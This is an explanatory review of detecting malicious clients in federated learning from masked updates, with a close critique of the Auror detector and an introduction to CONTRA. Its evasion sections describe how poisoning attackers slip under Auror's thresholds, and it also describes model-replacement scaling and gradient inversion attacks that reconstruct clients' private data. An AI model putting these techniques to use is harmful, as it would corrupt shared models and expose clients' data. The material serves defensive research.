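# Identifying malicious clients in collaborative learning from masked features

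## Collaborative learning, masked features and targeted poisoning

In collaborative learning, also called federated learning, many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train one machine learning model without pooling their data. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only an update, which is either the gradient or the change in model parameters from that training. The server combines the updates into a new version of the model.

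In collaborative learning, a malicious client can submit an update that plants an error in the shared model, so the server has reason to inspect every update. But clients have reason to hide theirs, because a curious server can work out parts of a client's data from its update. When clients hide their updates, the server receives masked features: updates, or quantities derived from them, whose original values are hidden by noise, random masks, encryption or summation. The term comes from Auror, a 2016 detector. The server has to find the malicious clients from these features, usually by looking for a small group whose contributions resemble one another.

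### The training round

*TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) describes federated learning with a central server. The server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the new parameters or the change in them. The server merges what the clients return into one model, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough.

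Merging usually means averaging, with more weight for clients that hold more data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, write one step as

$$\Theta^{t+1} = \Theta^t - \eta\,\frac{\sum_u \delta_u^t}{\sum_u |D_u|}, \qquad \delta_u^t = |D_u|\,\nabla L(D_u,\Theta^t)$$

Here Θᵗ is the model parameters in round t, D_u is the dataset of client u, L is the loss that training is meant to reduce, and η is the step size. A client with 200 records counts twice as much as a client with 100. The procedure is called FedSGD when each client computes one gradient per round, as in this formula. In FedAvg, clients take several training steps locally before returning the net change. The server needs only the two sums in the fraction, not any individual client's δ, and secure aggregation, explained below, relies on this.

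The number of clients varies widely. Training a phone keyboard's model might involve 10,000 phones per round, drawn from 10 million, so a given phone may take part only once. A consortium of hospitals has a handful of members, who take part in every round. A detector that records each client's behaviour over time is therefore much easier to use with hospitals than with phones.

Raw data stays with the clients for both legal and practical reasons. Medical records are subject to special legal rules, and a single hospital may have too few patients with a rare disease to train a useful model. The European Union's guide cites a brain tumour project in which no single location held enough data, and federated training let the partners avoid moving it all to one place. With no central store, a breach is also unlikely to expose every record used in training.

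### What a plain update gives away

Even when clients keep their records local, the updates they send can reveal what the records contain. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. Such a model commonly has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and the gradient for that parameter is non-zero only if the user typed the word, so anyone who reads the update can list words the user typed. An honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but studies what it receives, can do this.

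Recovering whole records is harder, and the difficulty depends on the set-up. The European Union's guide said in 2025 that reconstruction would not be straightforward and in most cases might not be possible, though it also warned against treating updates as anonymous. A later result suggests that this view of reconstruction was optimistic for at least some networks. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack on networks in which every input feeds every neuron of the first layer, and a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. If only one record x in a client's batch activates a neuron, the gradient of that neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient of its bias is c, for some number c. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. Earlier attacks of this type stopped when they ran out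 of such isolated records. The new attack subtracts each recovered record's contribution from the gradient, which often leaves another neuron with only one unrecovered record, so the division can be repeated.

Without altering the model, their server recovered on average 99.7% of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs, 94.7% of a batch of 128 and 17.5% of a batch of 256. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it recovered 48% of a batch of 64 and under 2% of a batch of 128. These results came from one FedSGD gradient of a two-layer network with random starting weights, so they describe early training better than later rounds, and the attack does not yet extend to FedAvg. Because recovery varies so much, a client cannot easily tell beforehand how much of its own batch the server could recover. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that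 gradients of language models may also expose sensitive text.

### Four kinds of masking

Clients can hide their updates in several ways, and each way leaves the server able to compute different things.

The simplest way to mask features is to add random noise. The server still receives one vector per client and can measure distances and angles between these noisy vectors. The noise largely cancels when the server averages the updates, since its standard deviation falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of clients, but each individual update keeps all of its noise. The noise also makes updates less similar to one another, an effect that a 2026 test of six defences measured.

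Noise can carry a formal guarantee called differential privacy. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The presence of one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ (a different quantity from the gradients above). At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.7. To obtain this guarantee, a client usually clips its gradients, shortening any that exceed a fixed length, to limit how much one record can change the result. It then adds noise in proportion to that length. A smaller ε requires more noise and tends to reduce accuracy.

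Secure aggregation hides each update completely and still delivers an exact sum. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. All arithmetic is modulo a number R, so values wrap around like hours on a clock. Bonawitz and colleagues first clip, scale and round the updates into whole numbers between 0 and R − 1, with R large enough that the true sum also fits.

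In an example with R = 20, three clients each hold an update of a single number. A and B are honest and hold 2 and 3, and C is malicious and holds 12. In a first draw of masks, A and B agree on 7, A and C on 16, and B and C on 11. In a second draw, the same pairs agree on 4, 1 and 16.

| Client | True update | First masks | Client submits | Second masks | Client submits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
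| A | 2 | +7 +16 | 5 | +4 +1 | 7 |
| B | 3 | −7 +11 | 7 | −4 +16 | 15 |
| C | 12 | −16 −11 | 5 | −1 −16 | 15 |
| Sum modulo 20 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The server gets the correct sum, 17, both times, but the individual submissions are useless to it. A and B have similar true updates, while C's is different. Yet A and C submit the same number under the first masks, and B and C do under the second. Any clusters the server found in the submissions would come from the masks and change with every draw. The server also can't work out A's true update from its submission of 5, because the total of A's masks is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 19. A 5 therefore fits a true update of 12 as well as one of 2. The same holds for real updates with millions of entries, since each entry has its own mask.

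Phones can lose their connection partway through the scheme. If C disconnects after the first masks are fixed, the server adds 5 and 7 and gets 12, although A and B hold only 5 between them. Clients therefore split the secrets behind their masks into shares and give these to one another, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. However, a client that was merely late would then have its masks removed and its update exposed. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes how a second, private mask for every client prevents this. For any one client, the others will help to remove either the pairwise masks or the private mask, but never both. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) proves the full protocol secure against honest-but-curious and malicious servers. The protocol adds traffic. According to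 *DisAgg* (2026), the server's overhead grows with the square of the number of clients, N, when every pair shares a mask, and a sparser network of pairs reduces this to roughly N log N.

A different approach divides trust between two servers. With secret sharing, client A could share the value 2 by sending 14 to one server and 8 to the other. Each number alone is random, but their sum is 22, which is 2 modulo 20. With homomorphic encryption, clients send ciphertexts that the servers can compute on without decrypting, and each server holds half of the key. In both cases, the servers can run a joint protocol that outputs, for example, the similarity between two clients' updates without revealing the updates. This makes it possible to compare individual clients, which secure aggregation rules out. Both methods require that the servers don't collude, because they could read every update by pooling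 what they hold.

Careless masking can leak information even without collusion. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined ShieldFL, a scheme in which two servers hid all gradients behind the same noise before comparing them. Subtracting one masked gradient from another cancels the shared noise, since (x + r) − (y + r) = x − y, and reveals the difference between the two gradients. A single compromised client could therefore have used its own gradient to work out all the others.

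The fourth method applies secure aggregation to groups. In Zhao, Wan and Guan's *ClusterGuard*, a verifiable lottery divides the clients into groups of equal size, and the server learns only the sum of each group's updates. It then discards groups whose sum is suspiciously long or points in an unusual direction. The lottery matters for privacy as well as fairness, because a server that could group one client with accomplices could subtract their updates from the sum and recover that client's update.

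Group sums can show the server which groups are suspicious, but not which clients in them are malicious. Zhao and colleagues assume fewer malicious clients than groups, so that at least one group is clean. With 100 clients in 10 groups, nine malicious clients could each be in a different group, and a server that rejected all nine groups would also exclude 81 honest clients. Smaller groups leave fewer suspects but hide each client among fewer others.

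### Targeted poisoning

Poisoning is tampering with training so that the finished model misbehaves. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks that degrade a model on all inputs from targeted attacks, which change its answers on inputs the attacker chooses. The first kind lowers the model's overall accuracy, but targeted poisoning mostly doesn't, so a server that only tests the model on normal data can miss it.

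In label flipping, the attacker relabels training examples of one class as another, such as every handwritten 7 as a 1, and the model learns the mistake. With a backdoor, the model makes the mistake on inputs that have a trigger or a particular trait. In the first such attack, from 2017, researchers pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later attacks on face recognition used sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

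Attackers also differ in how much of the client they control. An attacker who can alter only the data runs the official training program on poisoned records, so the update is a genuine gradient that points partly towards the wrong answer. Control of the client's software lets an attacker submit any numbers. This is called model poisoning, and it is far more powerful. If n clients have equal weight and training has nearly converged, the honest updates roughly cancel. A single client can then replace the current model G with a model X in one round by submitting n(X − G), because the server divides this by n and adds the result to G.

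Such an update is conspicuous because, with 100 clients, it is 100 times as long as the change it causes. Clipping would shorten it, and a length check would catch it. NIST observes that many defences try to exclude malicious updates before averaging, but that motivated attackers get past them by adding constraints to the calculation that generates the attack, so that the update stays within the defence's limits. An attacker who changes its behaviour to avoid the detector in use is called adaptive. Attackers may also run several clients at once and split the attack between them, which lets each update look more ordinary. It also helps them to keep taking part, because a model mostly forgets a backdoor when the compromised clients stop participating regularly.

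Masking makes these attacks easier. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that a client under secure aggregation can submit any erroneous parameters, and the server may have no validation data to detect them. However, NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice, and the real incidents it lists affected a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, none of which was a federated system.

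### Telling clients apart

Wu and colleagues point out that most defences against poisoning depend on distinguishing between updates, which privacy methods try to prevent. These defences generally distinguish updates in one of a few mathematical ways.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates a and b:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on length, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of exactly 1. An attacker therefore cannot change the score by stretching an update, but the score cannot be used to detect the stretching, so ClusterGuard checks length separately.

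The clustering method k-means sorts points into k groups, with k chosen by the user. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Applied to the true updates 2, 3 and 12 with k = 2, it puts A and B together and C alone. However, k-means returns k groups whatever the data look like, so with k = 2 it splits the clients even when all of them are honest. A detector built on it must also test whether the groups are far enough apart to suggest a malicious client.

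HDBSCAN is a density-based clustering method that does not need the number of clusters in advance. It estimates the density around each point from the distance to its near neighbours, links points into a hierarchy from dense to sparse, and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of densities. The user sets the minimum cluster size, and HDBSCAN labels points that belong to no cluster as outliers. With suitable settings, it can put all honest clients into one cluster and leave the rest outside it.

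These methods group clients but cannot identify which group is malicious. To do that, detectors rely on two shared assumptions. The first is that malicious clients' updates resemble one another more than they resemble honest ones, so they form a cluster. The second is that malicious clients are a minority, so the server should distrust the smaller cluster. The resemblance is to be expected because clients that all teach the model the same error push its parameters in similar directions. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey of the field, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that backdoor clients are easier to detect when they all inject the same trigger, and that attackers who give each client a different piece of the trigger are typically harder to catch.

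Honest clients can also break the premise. When clients' datasets come from different distributions, a hospital that treats an unusual disease will submit unusual updates in good faith. Two such hospitals may submit very similar updates, while a lone attacker has no accomplice whose updates would resemble its own.

### Measuring success

Researchers score detectors in several ways that do not always agree. The detection rate is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags. It needs to be reported with the share of honest clients flagged by mistake, because a detector that flags everyone has a detection rate of 100%. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and a detector flags 18 of them along with 8 honest ones, its detection rate is 90% and it wrongly flags 10% of the honest clients. Some papers instead report the retention rate, which is the share of updates the server keeps. If the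 server drops every flagged client in this example, the retention rate is 10% for malicious updates and 90% for honest ones.

The attack success rate measures the damage as the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the trained model labels as the attacker wants. A single missed client that submitted a heavily scaled update can keep this rate high even if the detector caught nearly everyone else, and the rate can be low without any detection if there were too few attackers to shift the average. It also needs a baseline, because even an unattacked model confuses some 7s with 1s. Accuracy on ordinary inputs shows how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness to everyone else. Raj and colleagues complain that studies differ in their datasets, division of data among clients, attack settings and metrics, so a detection rate of 90% in one paper may describe a much easier task than 80%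 in another.

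## Auror: clustering noise-masked gradients

In *AUROR* (2016), Shen, Tople and Saxena asked whether a server that sees only masked features can tell which clients are poisoning the model. Earlier defences checked training examples against a trusted model or against the labels of similar examples, so they needed data that a server in collaborative learning does not have. The paper's detector, Auror, uses only the noisy gradients that clients submit. It looks for individual parameters on which the clients split into two distinct groups and removes any client that is usually in the smaller group.

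### The host system

Shen and colleagues ran Auror on top of the training system from *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (Shokri and Shmatikov, 2015). Every client keeps a local copy of the model, and the server keeps the shared parameters. A client downloads the shared parameters, trains for one epoch (one pass through its own data) and subtracts each parameter's old value from its new one. Shokri and Shmatikov call these differences gradients. The client uploads all or some of them, and the server adds each uploaded difference to the matching shared parameter.

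Uploading only some gradients reduces accuracy only slightly. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a network reached 99.14% accuracy when clients shared a tenth of the gradients, compared with 99.17% when one party held all the data and 93.16% when a client trained alone.

Each client masks its gradient for each parameter by adding fresh random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. It then clips the result to the range from −γ to γ and uploads it. The server receives one noisy number per client and parameter, and knows which client sent it.

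Shokri and Shmatikov assumed that clients might be curious about one another's data but would not cheat. Shen and colleagues' threat model instead allows fewer than half of the clients to be malicious. The malicious clients know the training algorithm and can collude, but they run the official software and can change only their own data. The server is honest but curious.

### Label flipping with 30 clients

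For the first set of experiments, Shen and colleagues divided MNIST's 60,000 training images among 30 clients, 2,000 each. The model, a small network with two hidden layers, classified 86% of the test images correctly without an attack.

The attack is an extreme form of label flipping. To make the model classify 7s as 8s, a malicious client keeps only its images of 7, copies them until they fill its 2,000-image dataset, and labels every copy 8. It then trains as instructed. Each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, so a client starts with about 200 images of 7 and ends with ten copies of each. Three malicious clients are enough for the mislabeled 7s to outnumber the correctly labeled ones held by the other 27 clients.

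| Malicious clients | Mislabelled copies | Correct examples held by honest clients | Average attack success | Average accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (10%) | 6,000 | about 5,400 | 65% | 9 points |
| 6 (20%) | 12,000 | about 4,800 | 91% | 16 points |
| 9 (30%) | 18,000 | about 4,200 | 96% | 24 points |

The averages cover every pair of source and target digits. With 10% malicious clients, the success rate depended heavily on the pair. It was 94% for reading 0 as 6, but 3% for reading 4 as 0. The abstract's figure of 99% at this level is the maximum over all pairs. With 30% malicious clients, the success rate was at least 89% for every pair.

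A server with even a small set of correctly labelled test images would detect this attack. The poisoning lowered the model's accuracy by 24 points on average, and by 68 points in the worst case, reading 7 as 1. If the model had misread one digit completely and handled the other nine as before, its accuracy would have fallen by only about 9 points, so the poisoning also spoiled other digits.

The second dataset, GTSRB, contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Shen and colleagues gave each of 30 clients 1,300 images and trained a convolutional network, which reached 84% accuracy without an attack. They tried two attacks, one to make the model read a bicycle-crossing sign as a wild-animal sign and the other to make it read a 20 km/h limit as 80 km/h. With 10% malicious clients, these succeeded 31% and 26% of the time, respectively. The rates were 18% and 17% with 20% malicious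 clients, and 79% and 61% with 30%. At 30%, the attacks also reduced overall accuracy by 9 and 10 points. Adding malicious clients should not make an attack less successful, so results on this dataset probably varied a good deal from run to run.

### From gradients to suspects

Auror examines the first ten epochs of training, when honest and malicious gradients differ enough to separate. For each parameter, it collects the values that all clients submitted and uses k-means to divide the clients into two clusters. It keeps only the parameters for which the distance between the two cluster centres exceeds a threshold α. These are the indicative features, which poisoning seems to have affected.

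On every indicative feature, Auror marks the cluster with fewer than half of the clients as suspicious. An honest client can land there by chance, so one appearance is not enough. If J is the set of indicative features and S_j is the suspicious cluster for feature j, Auror flags client i when

$$\frac{\left|\{\,j\in J : i\in S_j\,\}\right|}{|J|} > \tau, \qquad \tau = 0.5$$

The server then discards everything the flagged clients sent and trains the model again without them.

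As an example, suppose six clients submit these values for one parameter:

| Client | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked gradient | −0.006 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

K-means puts A to D in one cluster, centred at −0.005, and E and F in another, centred at 0.017. The centres are 0.022 apart, which is more than the α of 0.02 that Shen and colleagues set for MNIST, so the parameter counts as indicative and Auror records one mark against each of E and F. Without E and F, k-means would still split the other four, for example into D alone and A, B and C together, but those centres would be only about 0.0013 apart, so Auror would drop the parameter.

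In the real experiments, honest clients were in the suspicious cluster for far fewer features than the vote required to flag them. When nine of the 30 clients trained the model to classify 7 as 8, Auror kept 64 indicative features, and two honest clients were in the suspicious cluster for three of them, or about 5%. The margin was narrower for the speed-limit attack on traffic signs. With three malicious clients, Auror kept only nine features, and two honest clients were in the suspicious cluster for two of them, or 22%.

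### Why the indicative features were all in the last layer

On both datasets, every indicative feature belonged to the network's last layer. Shen and colleagues attribute this to that layer's greater influence on the result, but the layer's arithmetic explains it more exactly.

The network ends in a softmax function, which turns the last layer's outputs into one probability per class. With cross-entropy, the loss function that usually accompanies softmax, the gradient for the bias b_k of class k on one training example is

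$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where p_k is the probability the model gives to class k, and y_k is 1 if the example has label k and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the model gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1. About a tenth of an honest client's images have the label 8, so its average gradient for that bias is about 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. All of a malicious client's images have the label 8, so its average is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. Training moves a parameter against its gradient, so the malicious client pushes the bias for 8 up hard while the honest clients barely move it.

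The last layer's weights show the same contrast, since each weight's gradient is p_k − y_k multiplied by the output of one hidden neuron. In earlier layers, the errors for all ten classes pass back through many weights with different signs, so much of the contrast cancels. For the attack that turns 7 into 8, Shen and colleagues plot a weight in the first hidden layer and a bias in the last layer. The two groups of clients are indistinguishable on the weight, where values are around a thousandth or less, but they separate on the bias, where the scale is about ten times larger.

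An indicative feature therefore mostly reflects how often each label occurs in a client's data. Such a feature works well against a client whose 2,000 images all have one label.

### Detection and retraining

Auror identified every malicious client on both datasets when they made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the total. After retraining without them, the attack success rate was below 5% in every case. With 10% malicious clients, the retrained MNIST model was as accurate as an unattacked one. It was 1 point less accurate with 20% and 3 points less accurate with 30%. Some loss is natural at 30%, because removing the nine malicious clients also removes their images, leaving 42,000 for training. On traffic signs, the bicycle attack succeeded at most 2% of the time after retraining, and accuracy did not fall.

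Shen and colleagues do not report how many honest clients Auror wrongly flagged. The small accuracy losses and the low counts of honest clients in suspicious clusters suggest there were few. But the images were divided randomly, so all honest clients had nearly the same mix of labels, which makes false alarms unlikely.

### Evading the threshold

Shen and colleagues also claim that an attacker can't evade Auror without making the attack ineffective. They tested two ways of evading it.

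An attacker could try to evade Auror by using fewer malicious clients. This failed on MNIST, where Auror detected even a single fully poisoned client among 30. On traffic signs, Auror detected a lone attacker 60% of the time, but the attack succeeded on only 3% of the chosen signs.

The other is to poison only part of each malicious client's data, which brings its gradients closer to the honest ones. In the six-client example, if E and F weakened their attack and submitted 0.012 and 0.014, their centre would move to 0.013. The distance to the honest centre would be 0.018, just under the threshold, and Auror would discard the parameter even though the two groups are still plainly separate. Shen and colleagues ran this kind of attack with clients that taught the model to read 5 as 3:

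| Malicious clients | Share of their data poisoned | Detection rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 33% | 21% |
| 10% | 18% | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 21% |
| 20% | 14% | 0% | 34% |
| 20% | 18% | 100% | 38% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 14% | 74% | 54% |
| 30% | 18% | 100% | 69% |
| 30% | 20% | 100% | 68% |

The attack success rates seem to describe the model before Auror removes anyone. One of them is 68% at a detection rate of 100%, which is hard to explain otherwise, because retraining brought success below 5% in the main experiments. When Auror detects nobody, the success rate also applies to the final model. This happens when six malicious clients each poison 14% of their data (280 images), so the final model classifies about a third of all 5s as 3s.

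With nine malicious clients, the outcome is harder to interpret because the averages fit two different cases. If Auror caught about three-quarters of them in every run, the damage to the retrained model would be below the 54% in the table. If it caught all nine in most runs and none in the rest, the whole attack would survive in about a quarter of the runs.

Shen and colleagues' conclusion that attackers who evade Auror cannot achieve their goal is hard to accept given their own earlier results. On traffic signs, with 10% malicious clients and no defence, the attacks succeeded 31% and 26% of the time, and Shen and colleagues cited these experiments as evidence that targeted poisoning is highly effective. Attackers who go undetected have a success rate of 34%, which is higher than both.

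Attackers who had already reduced their poisoning could also evade detection with little further loss of success. With 20% malicious clients, going from 18% to 14% poisoned data lowered the detection rate from 100% to 0% but the attack success rate only from 38% to 34%. The loss is larger compared with fully poisoned clients, whose average success over all digit pairs was 91% at that number of attackers. Auror therefore limits the damage, but the limit depends on the threshold and has not been proven, and the evidence for MNIST comes from a single digit pair.

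The traffic-sign results are less regular. When 20% of clients were malicious and poisoned half of their data, Auror detected 33% of them, and the attack succeeded 31% of the time. With 30% malicious clients and 70% poisoned data, Auror detected 96% of them, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time. Success rates also varied widely within a setting. In one where the average was 22%, individual results ranged from 1.6% to 57.8%. Auror caught all the attackers in that setting, but an attacker who stayed under the threshold might get a similarly high result.

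Choosing the threshold α is also a practical problem. Shen and colleagues used 0.02 for digits and 0.0045 for traffic signs, and they say the right value depends on the distribution of the training data. The server cannot see that data, so it would have to set α from gradients that may already include malicious ones, or from experiments on similar public data. They give no procedure for either.

### The missing noise level

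A detector for masked features is only as impressive as the mask is strong, and Shen and colleagues report neither the scale of their noise nor a privacy budget ε. The design of the host system shows how much this matters. Shokri and Shmatikov divide a client's budget equally among the gradients it uploads. If each gets a budget of b, their pseudocode adds Laplace noise with a scale of

$$\frac{9\cdot 2\gamma}{b} = \frac{18\gamma}{b}$$

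With b = 1, the scale of the noise is 18 times γ, the largest value a client may upload. After the cut-off, about 95% of the uploads from a true gradient of γ would be exactly γ or −γ, and the sign would be right only about 53% of the time. Such uploads can still train a model when many clients contribute, but a single upload gives almost no information about the true gradient. With b = 100, the scale of the noise is 0.18γ and the gradient is easy to infer. Shokri and Shmatikov tested budgets from 0.001 to 100 per parameter.

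Auror's experiments cannot have used all of Shokri and Shmatikov's settings. Their privacy tests set γ to 0.001, so two clients' uploads of a parameter could differ by at most 0.002 in one epoch. Even if k-means treated the ten epochs as one vector, the distance could not exceed about 0.006, and no parameter would reach the MNIST threshold of 0.02. Shen and colleagues must have allowed larger values, but how much noise they added to them is unknown. Without an attack, their model reached 86% accuracy with 30 clients holding 2,000 images each. In Shokri and Shmatikov's tests, a client with a similar kind of network and just 600 images reached 88% alone. Heavy noise could explain Auror's poor result, but so could a short training run.

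A budget per parameter also makes the protection look stronger than it is, because the budgets add up. One of Shokri and Shmatikov's MNIST networks has 105,506 parameters. A client that uploads a tenth of them with b = 1 uses a total ε of about 10,550 in a single epoch. The guarantee then allows one record to change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^10,550, which is too large to be meaningful. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) puts the system's total privacy loss per client on MNIST at more than several thousand. Its own method, which adds noise while training on data held in one place, reached 97% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 8.

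Shen and colleagues say that Auror inherits the host system's privacy guarantees, which is right in the sense that Auror only analyses numbers the server already receives. But those guarantees were already weak. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that the host system may leak information about local data to an honest-but-curious server. Auror's success is an example, since it depends on the server inferring something about the labels in each client's data despite the noise.

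In principle, detection and differential privacy for single records can coexist, because the guarantee weakens as more records change. For k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 0.01, changing one record can change a probability by at most about 1%, but for 2,000 records the factor is e^20, or nearly 500 million. A guarantee that hides any single image can therefore leave a wholly poisoned dataset visible. The same noise hides an attacker better when they poison fewer images. The 2026 test of six defences examined how well detectors work under stronger noise.

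Shokri and Shmatikov also suggested that clients could upload their gradients anonymously, so that a curious server could not link a client's uploads to each other. Auror would not work with this protection, because it needs those links to count how often the same client appears in the suspicious cluster. It would not work under secure aggregation either.

### Attackers outside the threat model

Auror's test attackers poisoned their data from the start and all taught the same error. Other behaviour causes difficulties that follow from the design.

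An attacker can evade Auror by training honestly for ten epochs and poisoning its data afterwards, because Auror then never examines a suspicious gradient. According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Auror assumes that attackers poison every round, although a single round can be enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

Attackers could also split into teams with different goals. Auror kept 64 indicative features when malicious clients turned 7 into 8, and 67 when they turned 1 into 4. Suppose two teams ran these attacks together and, in the extreme case, no feature responded to both. A client in the first team would then be suspicious on 64 of 131 features, or 49%, just below the 50% needed to flag it. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) lists trouble with several simultaneous backdoors among Auror's weaknesses, along with a high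 running time, because Auror clusters the clients again for every parameter and larger models have more parameters.

An attacker who controls the client's software has still more freedom. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a review of attacks and defences, that even crude attacks, such as submitting random numbers or reversing the sign of the update, have a notable impact on basic outlier detectors like Auror. Random numbers may work partly because Auror sorts clients into only two clusters. If E submits 0.3 and F submits −0.3 while A to D submit the same values as before, the best split leaves E alone and puts F in the majority with the honest clients. On another parameter, F may be alone and E in the majority. With many such attackers, each could be in the majority on enough parameters to escape the vote. These attacks damage the model in general and do not plant a chosen error.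 However, a client that can submit any numbers could also keep its last layer inconspicuous and put a targeted attack into earlier layers, where Auror never found an indicative feature.

### Honest clients with different data

In Auror, Shen and colleagues assume that masked features preserve the distribution of the training data as long as nobody poisons it. They infer that honest clients will have similar features, so a distinct minority must be malicious. This inference holds only if honest clients also have similar data, which the random division of MNIST and GTSRB ensured.

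Two papers disputed this for federated learning in 2019. *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) said that the assumption about masked features does not apply there. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) judged Auror unsuitable for uneven data. Neither group ran Auror, so both objections rest on argument alone.

Suppose an honest client holds only 8s, all correctly labelled. Early in training, its softmax gradient for the bias of 8 is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, the same as that of a malicious client that has relabelled 7s as 8s. The two clients' gradients for the last layer's weights may differ, because a 7 and an 8 activate different hidden neurons, but both clients' gradients are far from those of the majority, which holds mixed digits. The better the masked features preserve the data's distribution, the more clearly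 Auror would pick out the honest client as an outlier.

Auror would treat a specialised hospital like the client with only 8s, discarding data that the model may get from no other client. CONTRA and its successors tried to distinguish such clients from malicious ones.

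## CONTRA and its successors: malicious clients and honest clients with unusual data

Auror's rule of distrusting a distinct minority is safe only if honest clients have similar data. Researchers have since tried to distinguish honest clients with unusual data from malicious ones, either by looking for a different sign of malice or by giving the server extra information.

### How a server expels a rare disease

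Suppose eight honest hospitals train a classifier to label records as healthy, common disease or rare disease. Records at hospitals A to F are half healthy and half common disease. G and H are specialist centres, where 80% of the records are cases of the rare disease. At the start, the model gives each label a probability of 1/3. The average gradient for each label's bias in the last layer is then 1/3 minus the label's share of the hospital's records.

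| Hospitals | Healthy / common / rare | Gradient, healthy | Gradient, common | Gradient, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | 50% / 50% / 0% | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| G and H | 10% / 10% / 80% | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.47 |

K-means with two clusters puts G and H in a cluster of their own. Their gradients point in exactly the opposite direction to the others' (cosine similarity −1). If the server treats the smaller cluster as malicious and excludes it, training loses both hospitals and every record of the rare disease.

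Expelling G and H also keeps their gradients different from those of the other hospitals. The remaining hospitals all lower the bias for the rare disease, so the model soon gives that label a probability near 0. The gradient for this bias is then about 0 at A to F and about −0.8 at G and H, so the gap is 0.8, as it was at the start. If the server had kept G and H, the model would have begun to recognise the disease and their gradients would have shrunk.

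### Spreading data unevenly

Awan, Luo and Li studied this problem in *CONTRA* (2021), which tests three older defences on uneven data and proposes a new one. Earlier experiments had mostly used two extremes, giving clients either the same mix of labels or only one or two labels each. To cover the range between them, Awan and colleagues drew each client's mix of labels q from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1:

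$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

Here p is the overall mix of labels and α controls how closely each client's mix follows it. With ten equally common labels, two records drawn at random from one client have the same label with probability (1 + α/10)/(1 + α). This is 96% at α = 0.05, where most clients hold almost only one label, 55% at α = 1, and 18% at α = 10. At α = 1000 it is 10%, as it would be if every client had the same mix. Awan and colleagues believe that values between 1 and 100 represent real data best, but they offer no supporting measurements.

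Papers use α differently, so α values are not always comparable between them. A 2025 reassessment of backdoor defences, described below, divides each label among the clients instead of drawing a mix of labels for each client. If both papers followed their formulas as written, an α of 0.1 in the reassessment gives about the same mixes as an α of 1 in *CONTRA*.

### Krum and PCA-based clustering

Awan and colleagues ran label-flipping attacks on MNIST with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Plain averaging reached 90% accuracy without an attack and 77% with one.

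Krum, the first defence they tested, scores each update by its total distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the number the server expects to be malicious. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest total, while the variant Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. With the eight hospitals and f = 2, each total covers four neighbours. A to F all have a total of 0. G and H are at distance 0 from each other and about 1 from their other three nearest neighbours, so each has a total of about 3 and Multi-Krum drops both, as k-means did.

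Multi-Krum also let many attacks through. With 10% malicious clients, the attack success rate was 14% on even data and 38% on uneven data. Accuracy was 81% on even data and 68% at α = 0.05.

Another defence uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the updates vary most. The server plots the updates along the top two directions and looks for separate groups. Honest and malicious updates formed separate groups when 10% of clients were malicious and the data was evenly distributed, but overlapped heavily when 33% or 50% were malicious and the data was uneven (α = 1). Awan and colleagues attribute the overlap to the uneven data, but the share of malicious clients also rose, so their plots can't show how much each change contributed.

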